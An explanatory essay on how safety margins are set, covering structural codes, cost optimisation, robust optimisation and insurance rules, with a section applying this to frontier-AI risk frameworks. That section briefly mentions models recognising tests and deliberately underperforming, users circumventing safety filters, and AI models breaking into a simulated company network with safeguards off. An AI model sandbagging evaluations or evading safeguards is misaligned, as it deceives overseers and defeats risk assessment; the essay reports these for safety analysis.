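When a structure survives, we learn that its margin was large enough for the loads it met, but not how much of the margin was spare. Suppose 1,000 independent structures all survive their design lives. The chance of this would be 82% if each had a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing, and 99.9% if each had a one in a million chance. The record is therefore only weak evidence about which failure rate is right, even though the safer structures would need about a third more strength with the variations in the original lognormal example. Real records contain even less information, because a single storm tests many structures at once.

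British engineers discovered that their safety factor for reinforcing steel had some spare margin only because a steel shortage led them to lower it. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) recounts that the UK factor was 2.0 in the early 20th century. Decades of sound structures built at that value had not shown that a lower one would suffice. In 1939, the British Standards Institution cut the factor to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension. After the war, engineers judged the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both.

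The 1980 calibration also found an index of 7.4 for well-inspected brick walls and 2.5 for some steel members, and engineers accepted both. Differences in how the materials fail might justify part of the gap, but the walls' survival cannot show that they need so much more margin. Köhler and colleagues accept that low failure rates prove the codes provide enough safety, but they argue that the codes waste money and materials by spreading that safety unevenly.

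Calibration to past practice also assumes that future structures and loads will resemble past ones. Ellingwood writes in the NIST retrospective that judgement from experience works well while technology is stable or changes slowly. Before about 1950, low allowable stresses usually kept beams stiff enough as well as strong enough. With stronger steels and lighter structures, beams could be strong enough without being stiff enough, so engineers had to check more often for sagging and vibration. Loads can change too. In the lognormal example, a 15% rise in the mean load makes failure more than five times as likely, and decades of survival under the old load would not reveal the added risk.

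Better models can remove protection that no one knew was there. Standard design formulas often contain what Teichgräber calls hidden safeties. In the models that Köhler and colleagues used, the real bending capacity is on average 15% higher than the formula predicts for steel and 27% higher for aluminium. A more accurate formula would remove this margin but also reduce uncertainty, so code writers who adopt one may need to recalibrate the safety factors even if the structures and loads stay the same.

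The same problem could affect the vehicle with the 5.15 m stopping margin. Suppose a fleet has driven safely with that margin, and a new model halves the standard deviation of its errors from 2 m to 1 m. Matching the old reliability index of 2.58 would let the developer cut the margin to 2.58 m. Exceedances would stay at 0.5% while the brakes were sound. But if wear then lengthened every stop by 1 m, exceedances would rise to nearly 6%, compared with 1.9% under the old model and margin. Part of the old margin had protected the fleet against worn brakes, and matching the index would have removed that protection.

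## Weighing the cost of margin against the cost of failure

Writers of safety codes who match past practice copy old margins whether or not those margins were worth their cost. On the economic view, the right margin minimises the sum of its cost and the expected cost of failure, which is the probability of failure times the harm a failure does. The best probability of failure depends on how harmful failure is and how expensive extra margin is, so no single figure, such as the 0.5% in EU insurance rules, suits every system.

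### The cheapest margin

Suppose one failure to stop in time costs as much as providing 1,000 m of margin for a single stop, however far the vehicle overruns. For a margin of m metres, the cost per stop is:

total cost = m + 1,000 × probability that the error exceeds m

An extra centimetre of margin prevents only the failures whose errors fall within that centimetre. At the original margin of 5.15 m, about 0.0072% of errors fall in the next centimetre. Preventing those failures saves the equivalent of about 7 cm per stop and adds only 1 cm, so a longer margin is worthwhile. Larger errors are rarer, so each further centimetre saves less, until at 6.5 m it saves only the equivalent of the centimetre it adds.

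For normal errors with a standard deviation of σ and a failure cost of K metres, the best margin is:

m = σ × √( 2 ln( K / (σ√(2π)) ) )

The harm K appears only inside a logarithm and a square root, while σ also multiplies the whole expression.

| Case | Best margin, normal errors | Failures at that margin | Best margin, Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure costs 1,000 m, standard deviation 2 m | 6.5 m | 1 in 1,760 | 8.2 m |
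| Ten times the harm | 7.8 m | 1 in 20,600 | 14.9 m |
| Standard deviation 3 m | 9.4 m | 1 in 1,130 | 11.1 m |

With normally distributed errors, misjudging their spread matters more than misjudging the harm from a failure. The harm would have to be about 300 times greater to justify the 9.4 m margin that a standard deviation of 3 m requires. If a developer keeps a 6.5 m margin, the combined expected loss from margin and failures exceeds its minimum by the equivalent of 3.9 m of margin per stop when the harm is really ten times greater, but by 11.3 m when the standard deviation is really 3 m.

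The order reverses when the tails are heavy, as the last column shows for a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviations. A developer who keeps 8.2 m loses an extra 16.9 m per stop if the harm is ten times greater, but only 2.2 m if the standard deviation is 3 m. Large errors are common enough under this distribution that extra margin still prevents failures far from the mean.

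### Targets by consequence and cost of safety

JCSS sets targets for structures by applying this reasoning to simple representative examples. It classifies the consequences of failure by the ratio of construction cost plus direct failure cost to construction cost. Consequences are minor when the ratio is below 2, as for a farm building or a mast. Offices and apartment blocks usually fall between 2 and 5, and hospitals and main bridges between 5 and 10. The table gives the one-year target reliability index and the matching failure probability.

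| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

According to Köhler's *Target Reliability II* (2025), ISO 2394 contains the same values. At normal safety costs, the target failure probability is 20 times smaller for large consequences than for minor ones. For moderate consequences, it is 100 times smaller when safety is cheap than when it is expensive. The cost of safety therefore affects these targets at least as much as the severity of the consequences does.

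JCSS recommends a lower reliability target when loads or strengths are very uncertain (a coefficient of variation above 40%), because high reliability would then be prohibitively expensive. The vehicle example shows the same pattern. When its standard deviation rises to 3 m, the best margin grows by nearly half, yet failures still become more frequent. JCSS also recommends higher reliability for parts that would collapse without warning, since a warning gives people time to limit the harm.

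Existing structures get lower targets because strengthening a finished building usually costs far more than adding strength during design. The vehicle's best margin would likewise fall, from 6.5 m to 4.9 m, if each metre cost ten times as much, so that a failure cost only as much as 100 m of margin. Nowak and Kaszyńska, in *Target reliability for new, existing and historical structures*, recommend lowering the target reliability index by 1.0 for existing structures. For a main component that can share its load with others, the 50-year target falls from 3.5 to 2.5, which makes the nominal failure probability about 27 times higher. Inspections every five or ten years partly justify the difference, because they reduce uncertainty about the structure's condition.

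The economic targets depend more on past practice than they appear to. Nowak and Kaszyńska say the data needed to calculate an optimum are hard to obtain, and suggest using the reliability of existing designs as a reference. The National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation* says code writers usually set low failure probabilities for high-consequence events "somewhat arbitrarily and on the basis of judgment".

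### Putting a value on lives

An optimum that counts deaths needs a value for preventing one. Rackwitz (2002), in *Risk acceptability and optimization*, derives one from the life quality index, a measure of welfare that combines income with life expectancy:

L = (g^q / q) × e

Here g is the yearly income per person available for reducing risk, e is life expectancy, and q is the share of life spent in paid work divided by the remaining share. The reasoning behind q is that people weigh income against free time when they choose their working hours, so their choice shows how much income they would give up for more life. With q at about 0.19, a 1% gain in life expectancy is worth about 5% of g each year. For an income of $14,500 and a life expectancy of 77 years, Rackwitz calculates that preventing one death is worth about $500,000.

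Other estimates he cites run from under $1 million to over $10 million. Rackwitz replies that spending at the higher values is inefficient because the same money could save more lives elsewhere. The economic view is also easier to defend when errors have thin tails, because the choice of value then has a limited effect on the margin. Multiplying the cost of the vehicle's failure by 20 raises the best margin only from 6.5 m to 8.1 m. With the Student's t errors, the same change raises it from 8.2 m to 17.8 m, so the disagreement over the value matters a great deal.

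The value of a larger margin also depends on the discount rate. Suppose a building costs $10 million, its collapse would cause another $30 million of losses, and its owners always rebuild. In Rackwitz's model, the expected cost of all future failures is the yearly failure probability times $40 million, divided by the interest rate. Cutting the yearly probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 is worth $180,000 at 2% interest but only $72,000 at 5%. Rackwitz argues for public rates of around 2%, below market rates, because high rates give almost no weight to harm to later generations. At 7.5%, a loss of $1 in 100 years counts for less than a tenth of a cent today.

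Minimising cost may leave people at too much risk, even when the calculation includes a value for lives. Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design*, point out that the JCSS targets come from monetary optimisation and do not guarantee acceptable safety. The 2015 edition of ISO 2394 therefore adds a minimum reliability, based on how much society is willing to pay to save one more life. *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization* uses the higher of the cost-minimising index and the minimum acceptable one.

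Rackwitz replies that the minimum rarely matters, because structures designed to minimise cost are almost always safer than it requires. His figures suggest an exception for cheap structures that could kill many people. If a $1 million grandstand collapsed and killed 20 people, rebuilding it and paying compensation of $500,000 per death would come to $11 million, before other losses. But he bases the minimum on the value of reducing everyone's risk, about $1.9 million per expected death, which puts the same collapse at $38 million. A grandstand designed to minimise cost would therefore be too weak to meet the minimum.

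### When other people bear the harm

Adding up costs ignores who bears them. If an owner bears only a tenth of the harm and bystanders bear the rest, the owner would minimise their own costs with a margin of 4.9 m instead of 6.5 m, which would make failures about 13 times as frequent. The straightforward fix within the economic view is to count everyone's losses, and regulators or courts can make the owner do so.

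Some people still face the risk but gain nothing from the savings. Rackwitz argues that those who gain should compensate those who lose, through higher incomes or more leisure, until the losers' quality of life is at least as high as before. He also considers a project reasonable only if it benefits every party, including its users and society. These conditions answer the objection if someone enforces them, but the calculation does not ensure that the losers receive compensation. Payments after a fatal accident also cannot compensate the person who died.

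### The price of robustness

Bouyamourn uses "price of robustness" for the performance that DRO gives up when conditions do not change, citing a 2004 paper of that name by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. The price was small in his simulations with 75 Tennessee schools, which tested how well a few selected schools predict the effect of smaller classes elsewhere. When the schools did not change, DRO had an average error of 0.40 test-score points, compared with 0.37 for the best rival method. When they became more disadvantaged by one standard deviation, the errors were 1.22 and 3.83, respectively. DRO therefore has the lower expected error if the chance of such a shift exceeds about 1%. But the simulation gave DRO the correct direction of the shift in advance.

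An ambiguity set can also lead a developer to overprotect against a rare event. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a power system with 1.5 units of generating capacity. Planners can add up to 1.5 more at 0.4 per unit. Generating a unit of electricity costs 1, and failing to supply a unit costs 10. Demand is 2 units or less 99% of the time and 4 units the other 1%.

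Under these probabilities, the cheapest plan adds 0.5 units, enough to meet a demand of 2. Each unit beyond that saves 9 in the rare event and nothing otherwise, so it is worth building only if 9 times the event's probability exceeds 0.4, which requires a probability above about 4.4%. With a radius of 0.15, the worst distribution moves 7.5% of the probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4, which raises the rare event's probability from 1% to 8.5%. DRO therefore adds the full 1.5 units. If the true probability is 1%, this raises the expected total cost from 1.88 to 2.19.

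Shen and colleagues address this by combining the Wasserstein distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalizes large relative changes in probability. In the example, this limits the probability of the rare event to 4.79%. That is above the break-even point, so planners would still add more than 0.5 units.

The remedy worked better in a five-node test system with ten years of weather and demand data. Ordinary DRO raised the probability of the extreme scenario from 2.2% to 15.0%, and the remedy limited it to 7.5%. On held-out data, the remedy cut costs in normal conditions by about 8.5% and left unmet demand in extreme conditions almost unchanged, so some of the storage spending under ordinary DRO had added almost no protection. But adding the extreme scenario to ordinary DRO slightly reduced total investment in this system, so the jump in the simple example does not show how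 much DRO usually overbuilds.

Whether 1.5 units is too much depends on how much planners trust the 1% estimate. If a changing climate could plausibly make the event five times as likely, its probability would exceed the break-even point and the extra capacity would be worth building.

### The dispute over the insurance risk margin

European insurers hold a risk margin in addition to their expected claims and their 99.5% capital requirement. If an insurer fails, this money is meant to pay another firm to take over its policies. The old EU formula projects the capital that the policies will require in each future year, discounts it to today and sets the margin at 6% of the total. Long-term policies therefore need a large risk margin.

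In July 2024, Insurance Europe, which represents the industry, called the formula excessive and volatile. It put the total margin at €141 billion and argued that this raised prices and restricted investment. The EU has since cut the rate to 4.75%, which reduces the margin by about 21%. Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026) also describes a new factor that gives later years less weight because some risks decline over time. The Commission's 2025 proposal multiplied the charge by 0.96 for each year into the future, with a maximum reduction of 50%. Insurance Europe wanted a factor of 0.925 and no limit on the reduction.

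The effect is greatest for long-term policies, as an insurer that needs €100 million of capital every year would find. The figures ignore discounting.

| Formula | Risk margin, one year | Risk margin, 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, no time factor | €6.0 million | €180 million |
| 4.75%, factor 0.96, reduction limited to 50% | €4.75 million | €90 million |
| 4.75%, factor 0.925, no limit | €4.75 million | €57 million |

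The UK had already gone further. Insurance Europe reports that the UK regulator supported a 70% cut for long-term business, using a lower rate and a factor of 0.9. The EU changes apply from 30 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Insurance quarterly legal and regulatory update* (2026). The European actuaries' association (AAE) welcomed the time factor but noted that it and the lower rate together could significantly affect insurers' resilience, especially in long-term business.

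If the €141 billion costs insurers 6% a year, the rate in the old formula, the margin costs about €8.5 billion a year. On the economic view, the margin is justified if it prevents at least that much harm. Insurance Europe instead compares Europe with other countries, such as the United States and Canada, that have no such margin. This shows that European insurers have higher costs than some competitors, but not that the protection is worth less than it costs.

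### Ruin and heavy tails

A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 million, but a firm worth $500 million could survive losing $1 million and not $1 billion. Rackwitz's main model assumes that owners rebuild after every failure, and JCSS makes a similar assumption for its targets. This assumption fails when a loss leaves no one to rebuild or destroys something irreplaceable. Nowak and Kaszyńska accordingly recommend targets for historic structures that are at least as high as those for new ones, and higher where damage would be irreparable.

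Defenders of the economic view can include the lost future in the cost of failure. If errors are normally distributed, a thousandfold increase in harm raises the vehicle's best margin only from 6.5 m to 9.9 m. For structures whose cost ratio exceeds 10 and whose failure would also cause a very large loss in absolute terms, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis instead of a standard target. It accepts that the result may be a decision not to build.

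When errors have very heavy tails, the calculation can have no answer. Suppose the errors follow a Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom and a scale of 1 m, and the harm is 10 units for each squared metre of overrun. The expected cost is then infinite at every margin, and each extra metre saves an infinite amount, so no finite margin is best. If harm has an upper limit, as real losses arguably do, a best margin exists, but it depends almost entirely on that limit, which developers cannot estimate from the data. The best margin is about 117 m if harm stops growing once the overrun reaches 100 m, and about 1,170 m if it stops growing at 1,000 m. Developers may do better to limit the harm directly, for example by building a barrier that stops the vehicle.

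## Adding margin for what the calculation omits

An economic optimum is reliable only if the probabilities used to calculate it are. If the analyst overlooks a way for the system to fail, the calculation in effect gives that failure zero probability and adds no margin for it. On the last of the six views, such omissions are the main reason to have a margin, and the developer justifies the margin's size by pointing to weaknesses in the assessment.

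Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, compare safety factors with probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely failures are and how much damage they would do. They find it particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure helps. But they argue that in most applications the uncertainties are too great for it to give an objective probability of failure, so engineers still need safety factors for dangers that have no meaningful probability. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, likewise treats coping with such dangers as part of the purpose of safe design.

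The opposing view is that a safety factor means little without a probability. Strength and load both vary, so their ratio has a distribution of values. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that a single safety factor marks only one point in that distribution, such as its mean, and that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety.

### Margin that looks wasteful

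Suppose an engineer gives the vehicle a safety factor of 1.5, or 75 m of clear road for a predicted stop of 50 m. The 25 m margin is 12.5 standard deviations, so under the normal distribution the vehicle would practically never need most of it. If a failure is as bad as 1,000 m of extra margin, the economic calculation would cut the margin to 6.5 m. But if the model omits ice, and ice lengthens every stop by 20 m, the vehicle stops in time 99.4% of the time with the 25 m margin and practically never with the 6.5 m margin.

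The larger margin works because ice, like ordinary scatter, adds to the stopping distance. But if the vehicle's camera fails to detect an obstacle, the vehicle never brakes, so 75 m of clear road is no better than 55 m.

Fauriat (2026) describes this limit in general terms in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*. An analyst who multiplies a structural load by 1.5 assumes that they have listed the failure modes that matter, and that anything missing is of a similar size. A failure mode that no one listed is absent from the calculation, so it does not widen the error bars. Fauriat's example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had given too little weight to how the rubber seals would behave at temperatures outside the range they had studied.

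Fauriat's argument narrows Doorn and Hansson's claim without refuting it. A danger with no meaningful probability can still act through a quantity that the margin covers, as ice does. Extra margin helps against such dangers, but it may do nothing about collapses whose causes lie outside the design model.

Engineers can also combine a probability with a judgement. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposes an allowable risk together with an "uncertainty factor" for incomplete information. The vehicle's developer could calculate 5.15 m for a 0.5% risk and multiply it by 1.5, which gives 7.73 m. The vehicle would need the same margin if the standard deviation were 3 m instead of 2 m, so the developer can defend the factor by explaining why the true standard deviation could be 50% higher than measured.

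### The EU's safety margin for AI models

The European Union's guidance for the most advanced general-purpose AI models includes a margin of this kind. The EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with making biological weapons. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Regulators presume that developers who follow the Code comply with the Act, which gives them a strong incentive to sign it, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

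Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a developer defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using a safety margin that is "appropriate" and takes account of three sources of error:

| Source of error | The Code's examples | A similar problem for the vehicle |
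|---|---|---|
| The risk itself | The model becomes more capable after the assessment | The brakes wear after testing |
| The assessment | Testers fail to bring out the model's full abilities, or similar assessments have been inaccurate | Test drivers never brake on ice |
| The safeguards | Someone circumvents or disables them | Someone switches off the emergency brake |

The Code gives no number for the margin, and developers may describe the risks in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Before putting a model on the market, they must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risks and details the margin. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

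A developer could still calculate a margin in numbers. Suppose a tier begins when a model can solve 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and the new model solves 30%. Outside testers got 10 percentage points more out of the previous model than the developer did, and updates after its release added another 5. Adding both gains to the new model's score as a margin gives 45%, which is below the tier. If the outside testers had gained 15 points instead of 10, the total would be 50% and the model would reach the tier. The AI Office could check both gains against the developer's records.

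Safeguards are harder to include in such a sum. If a filter normally blocks requests for help with hacking, someone who gets around it may gain access to everything the model can do. So the developer also has to ask whether the risk would be acceptable if the filter failed.

### Warning levels below the danger thresholds

*Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) describes how version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026, places warnings below its main thresholds. The framework defines five critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold "marginally below" each level to signal that a model may reach that level in the foreseeable future, possibly before its next scheduled assessment. Google also added two lower "tracked" levels, one for weapons that could cause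 significant but not severe harm and one for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation.

The description gives no figure for "marginally", but the alert must be far enough below the critical level to give warning in time. If a model's test score rises by 3 points a month and assessments are four months apart, the gap must be at least 12 points. Faster progress requires a wider gap or more frequent tests.

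Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses one of its most powerful models separately against the critical and tracked levels. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it also considers whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform. The EU's margin is meant to cover this kind of weakness in an assessment. In September, Google withheld the model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Restricting access also provides some protection if the assessment is wrong, because fewer people can exploit the error.

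A buffer below a threshold stops helping once a model has passed the threshold. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model in November 2026. Protection against misuse of such a model depends on safeguards and limits on access, so the margin has to allow for those measures failing.

### A jump between models

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how far a capability can move between models. The institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It had stronger security than the small network that an AI model had first broken into by April 2026, and the designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

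| OpenAI model | Successful break-ins | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". So specialists in measuring these abilities underestimated how soon a model would succeed, and a developer's margin should allow for similar mistakes.

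Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team defended the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore does not measure the danger from the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. These conditions matter less for comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, provided that both models faced them.

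A test that counts only complete break-ins can make a model look much further from a threshold than it is. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps and one failed step ends the attempt. A model that completes each step 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts, while one that completes each step 99% of the time succeeds in 82%. Models that can retry failed steps will improve along a different curve, but the problem remains. A developer who sets a buffer of 20 percentage points on complete break-ins might see one model score near zero and the next score far above the threshold. Measuring progress on individual steps would give earlier warning.

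### Numerical targets in aviation

Aviation regulators set numerical limits on how often aircraft systems may fail, with stricter limits for more harmful failures. A failure with minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may occur once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide a system's limit among its hardware components. For software, they require a more rigorous development process where a failure would do more harm, and do not normally assign failure probabilities.

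Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, extends the numerical approach to a neural network that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft is taxiing, so that the system can warn the pilots. The method has four steps:

1. Set the limit. An earlier safety assessment allowed missed detections on 4 in 10,000 flights. Halving this to allow for two signs on an average four-hour flight gives 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.
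2. Define a failure. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.
3. Calculate the accuracy needed. If misses in different images are independent, the system exactly meets the limit when the network misses the sign in 12.4% of images. Pai sets a stricter limit of 10%, so the network must find the sign in at least 90% of the images that contain one.
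4. Calculate the size of the test. The measured miss rate may differ from the true one by chance. Pai allows an error of 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and accepts a probability of 0.1% that the error is larger. The number of independent test samples must then be at least ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or about 26,400.

At a miss rate of 10%, the calculated chance of missing a sign is about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the limit. An auditor can check every step, but the method still relies on judgement, because Pai chose to use half the gap in the last step and did not derive that fraction from the safety limit. Using the whole gap would require about 6,600 samples, and using a quarter of it about 106,000.

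The calculation also assumes that errors in successive images from one camera are independent, which Pai acknowledges is unrealistic. Suppose low sun affects one approach in 100 and raises the miss rate to 50% for each of the 12 images, while the average miss rate across all approaches stays at 10%. The system would then miss about 39 signs in 10,000, nearly 20 times the limit, although the network would still meet its accuracy requirement. Pai uses the independence assumption only to set the requirements and says developers must verify the system with realistic, correlated data.

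Standards for road vehicles and medical devices put more weight on the design process. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that developers can remove only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar. ISO 14971:2019, which covers medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and does not specify an acceptable level.

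### Auditing a margin without a number

The main objection to the EU's approach is that a margin without a number is hard to check and easy to shrink. CSET reported in 2025 that developers had almost never defined the level of risk they considered acceptable, and warned that commercial interests could interfere with caution. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to set their criteria in advance, but a developer can still leave a tier unchanged and reduce the margin below it. In the hacking example, cutting the allowance for weak testing from 15 points to 10 brings the model back below the tier. Developers are most tempted to do this when a finished model is close to the tier and a delay would be expensive.

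Outsiders often can't see such a change, because developers are required to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only under limited conditions. Anthropic (2026) is more open about changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It published a marked-up comparison for each of the three new versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Such comparisons show every change of wording, but not whether a developer has started to interpret an unchanged word, such as "appropriate", more loosely.

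Stating a margin as a number makes reductions visible, though it does not prevent regulators from making them. When EU regulators adopted a 39% equity stress instead of the 45% their advisers had recommended, anyone could compare the two figures with past market falls.

Defenders of unnumbered margins reply that a precise number can give false confidence. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that methods for random hardware failures do not suit software. A worn part may fail at a known average rate, but a software fault causes failures whenever its triggering conditions occur. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and warns that trying will not reveal the design faults that cause harm.

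Pai agrees that the sign detector is not random, since it always gives the same answer for the same image. But the images it receives vary, so it still has a long-run failure rate for a given mix of images. This is a good answer to the claim that a failure probability is meaningless, but it does not fully answer Khlaaf's objection. The rate applies only to that mix, and the average does not show whether low sun causes most of the failures.

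Teams can also pass on a number without the assumptions behind it. Fauriat describes this happening when one specialist's prediction becomes the next specialist's input. A safety assessor who is told that the sign detector fails twice in 10,000 operations may not know that the calculation assumes independent images.

These are good reasons to publish the assumptions behind a number, but not to leave the number out. A developer can list each weakness in the assessment, give an allowance for it and explain how it chose that allowance. Where there are no data, the allowance will be a guess, but later tests can show whether it was too small. Regulators should be able to examine such arguments individually, because the Code's drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

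A list of weaknesses will leave out dangers that no one has thought of, and developers cannot calculate an allowance for those. They can limit the damage by giving access to a few vetted users first, watching for problems and withdrawing the model if necessary. The Code includes all these measures, but they work only if someone notices the problem in time, and a developer cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded.

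## Can past data show how large a margin a shift will need?

Developers who use past data to set a margin have to assume that the next shift will resemble something already recorded. Insurance regulators assume the same when they use past losses to set capital requirements. People who add margin to cover what the data omits doubt that any record is complete enough.

Researchers have tested margins based on past data in simulations, where they know the true distribution and can change it, and on real differences between places and years. The margins mostly held when the new conditions resembled the old ones. They often failed when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, and a larger radius rarely fixed this.

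### Better coverage without better decisions

Guo compared several ways of setting a radius on 25,000 newsvendor problems with the same costs as in the earlier example. The problems covered five kinds of demand distribution and five sample sizes, from 20 to 500. Demand did not change between training and use, so the test was easy.

One method centred the ambiguity set on the raw sample and chose the radius by bootstrap. The other three centred it on a distribution fitted to the sample. Of these, one used a radius predicted by a trained model, another added a conformal correction to that prediction, and the third used one large fixed radius. The target coverage was 95%.

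| Centre | Radius | Coverage | Average radius | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sample | Bootstrap | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Fitted distribution | Predicted | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Fitted distribution | Predicted, conformal correction | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Fitted distribution | Fixed | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

Unlike the bootstrap radii, the conformal radii met the target, but regret was 80% higher with them. The radius cannot have caused this difference, because it does not change the vendor's order in this problem. All three methods with a fitted centre had the same regret, although the fixed radius was more than twice as large as the others. The fitted distribution led to worse orders than the raw sample did. A vendor who minimised the average cost on the sample, without DRO, would also have had a regret of 0.68.

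Guo calculated these coverage figures numerically from a grid of percentiles and did not prove a limit on the grid's error. Conformal coverage also varied widely within the overall figure, from 84.4% to 98.3% across the 25 combinations of distribution and sample size. It fell clearly short in several combinations with small, contaminated samples.

Guo also simulated 4,000 portfolio problems, each with five assets and 25 observations. Here a larger radius does change the decision, because it splits the money more equally among the assets. The true distribution fell within the conformal radius in 95.3% of problems, within the uncorrected predicted radius in 80.9%, and within the bootstrap radius in none. Yet the certificates held in every problem with every method. Average regret differed by only 0.03% between the conformal and bootstrap radii, so the investor gained almost nothing from covering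 the whole distribution.

The portfolio coverage figures are proxies, because Guo replaced the Wasserstein distance with a smoothed approximation that is easier to compute. In ten cases where an exact answer was available, the approximation was off by 25% on average. An error of that size cannot explain the gap between 0% and 95%, but it makes the close match between 95.3% and the target less meaningful.

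### New inputs and wrong models

In Guo's next experiment, a neural network predicted the distribution of outcomes from the inputs, and a conformal method set the radius around its prediction. Guo tested this combination on 1,000 problems with familiar inputs, 1,000 in each of two input regions missing from the training data, and 1,000 for which the predictive model was deliberately wrong. A simpler method ignored the inputs and centred the set on the raw sample. All the coverage figures are smoothed proxies, as before.

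| Condition | Ignores inputs | Uses inputs | Uses inputs, with added margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 95.3% | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Unseen low region | 95.5% | 91.0% | 97.6% |
| Unseen high region | 95.5% | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| Wrong model | 68.9% | 19.4% | 33.2% |
| All conditions | 88.8% | 70.3% | 81.4% |

Guo fixed the added margin before the test. It restored coverage in both unseen regions but was larger than necessary on familiar inputs. With the wrong model, it still left two-thirds of the problems uncovered. A margin can cover errors somewhat larger than those in the calibration data, but we can't tell from those data how large a wrong model's errors will be.

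A method that ignored the inputs had better coverage than the network in all four conditions, and its average regret was about 9% lower. Using the inputs gave the network more information but also more ways to fail when conditions changed.

Past data became useful again once they included the new conditions. In Guo's simulation of 1,500 observations with an abrupt change, a fixed conformal rule covered the distribution at 59.3% of steps and never recovered. An adaptive rule of the kind Gibbs and Candès developed covered it at 94.9% of steps and took 123 observations after the change to recover. A third rule, which gave recent data more weight, covered it at 94.7% of steps but took 292 observations to recover. These figures are proxies too, and they come from a single simulated sequence, so the difference between the last two rules could be due to chance.

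A fleet of vehicles might collect 123 stops in a few minutes. An investor with monthly results would need ten years to collect as many, and an insurer with one result a year would need more than a century.

### Eighteen years of stock returns

Guo also tested the methods on US stock returns from December 2007 to December 2025. The investor divided money among 49 industries and changed the allocation every month. No one knows the true distribution of returns, so Guo used a noisy proxy for coverage: whether each ambiguity set contained the returns from a later block of trading days.

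| Method | Proxy coverage | Yearly return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | – | 10.3% | 55.3% |
| Bootstrap radius | 0% | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Predicted radius | 77.3% | 10.4% | 53.4% |
| Predicted radius, added margin | 94.0% | 10.4% | 55.1% |

The added margin brought coverage close to the 95% target but left the investor with nearly equal shares in each industry, which protects against misjudging one industry but not against a crash that hits all of them. The bootstrap portfolio had the smallest loss even though its ambiguity sets never contained the later returns. The test shows that a margin can achieve high coverage and still give almost no protection against the loss an investor fears most. It does not show which method is best, because the uncertainty ranges for the returns overlap and 18 years contain few crashes.

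Guo's design left only 12 calibration periods for each decision, too few for the conformal methods to give a finite radius at 95%.

### The cost of guessing the shift wrongly

If a developer cannot estimate the size of a shift from past data, they have to guess it. Li and colleagues measured how much wrong guesses hurt performance under both DRO and robust satisficing, which starts from a tolerable loss instead of a radius.

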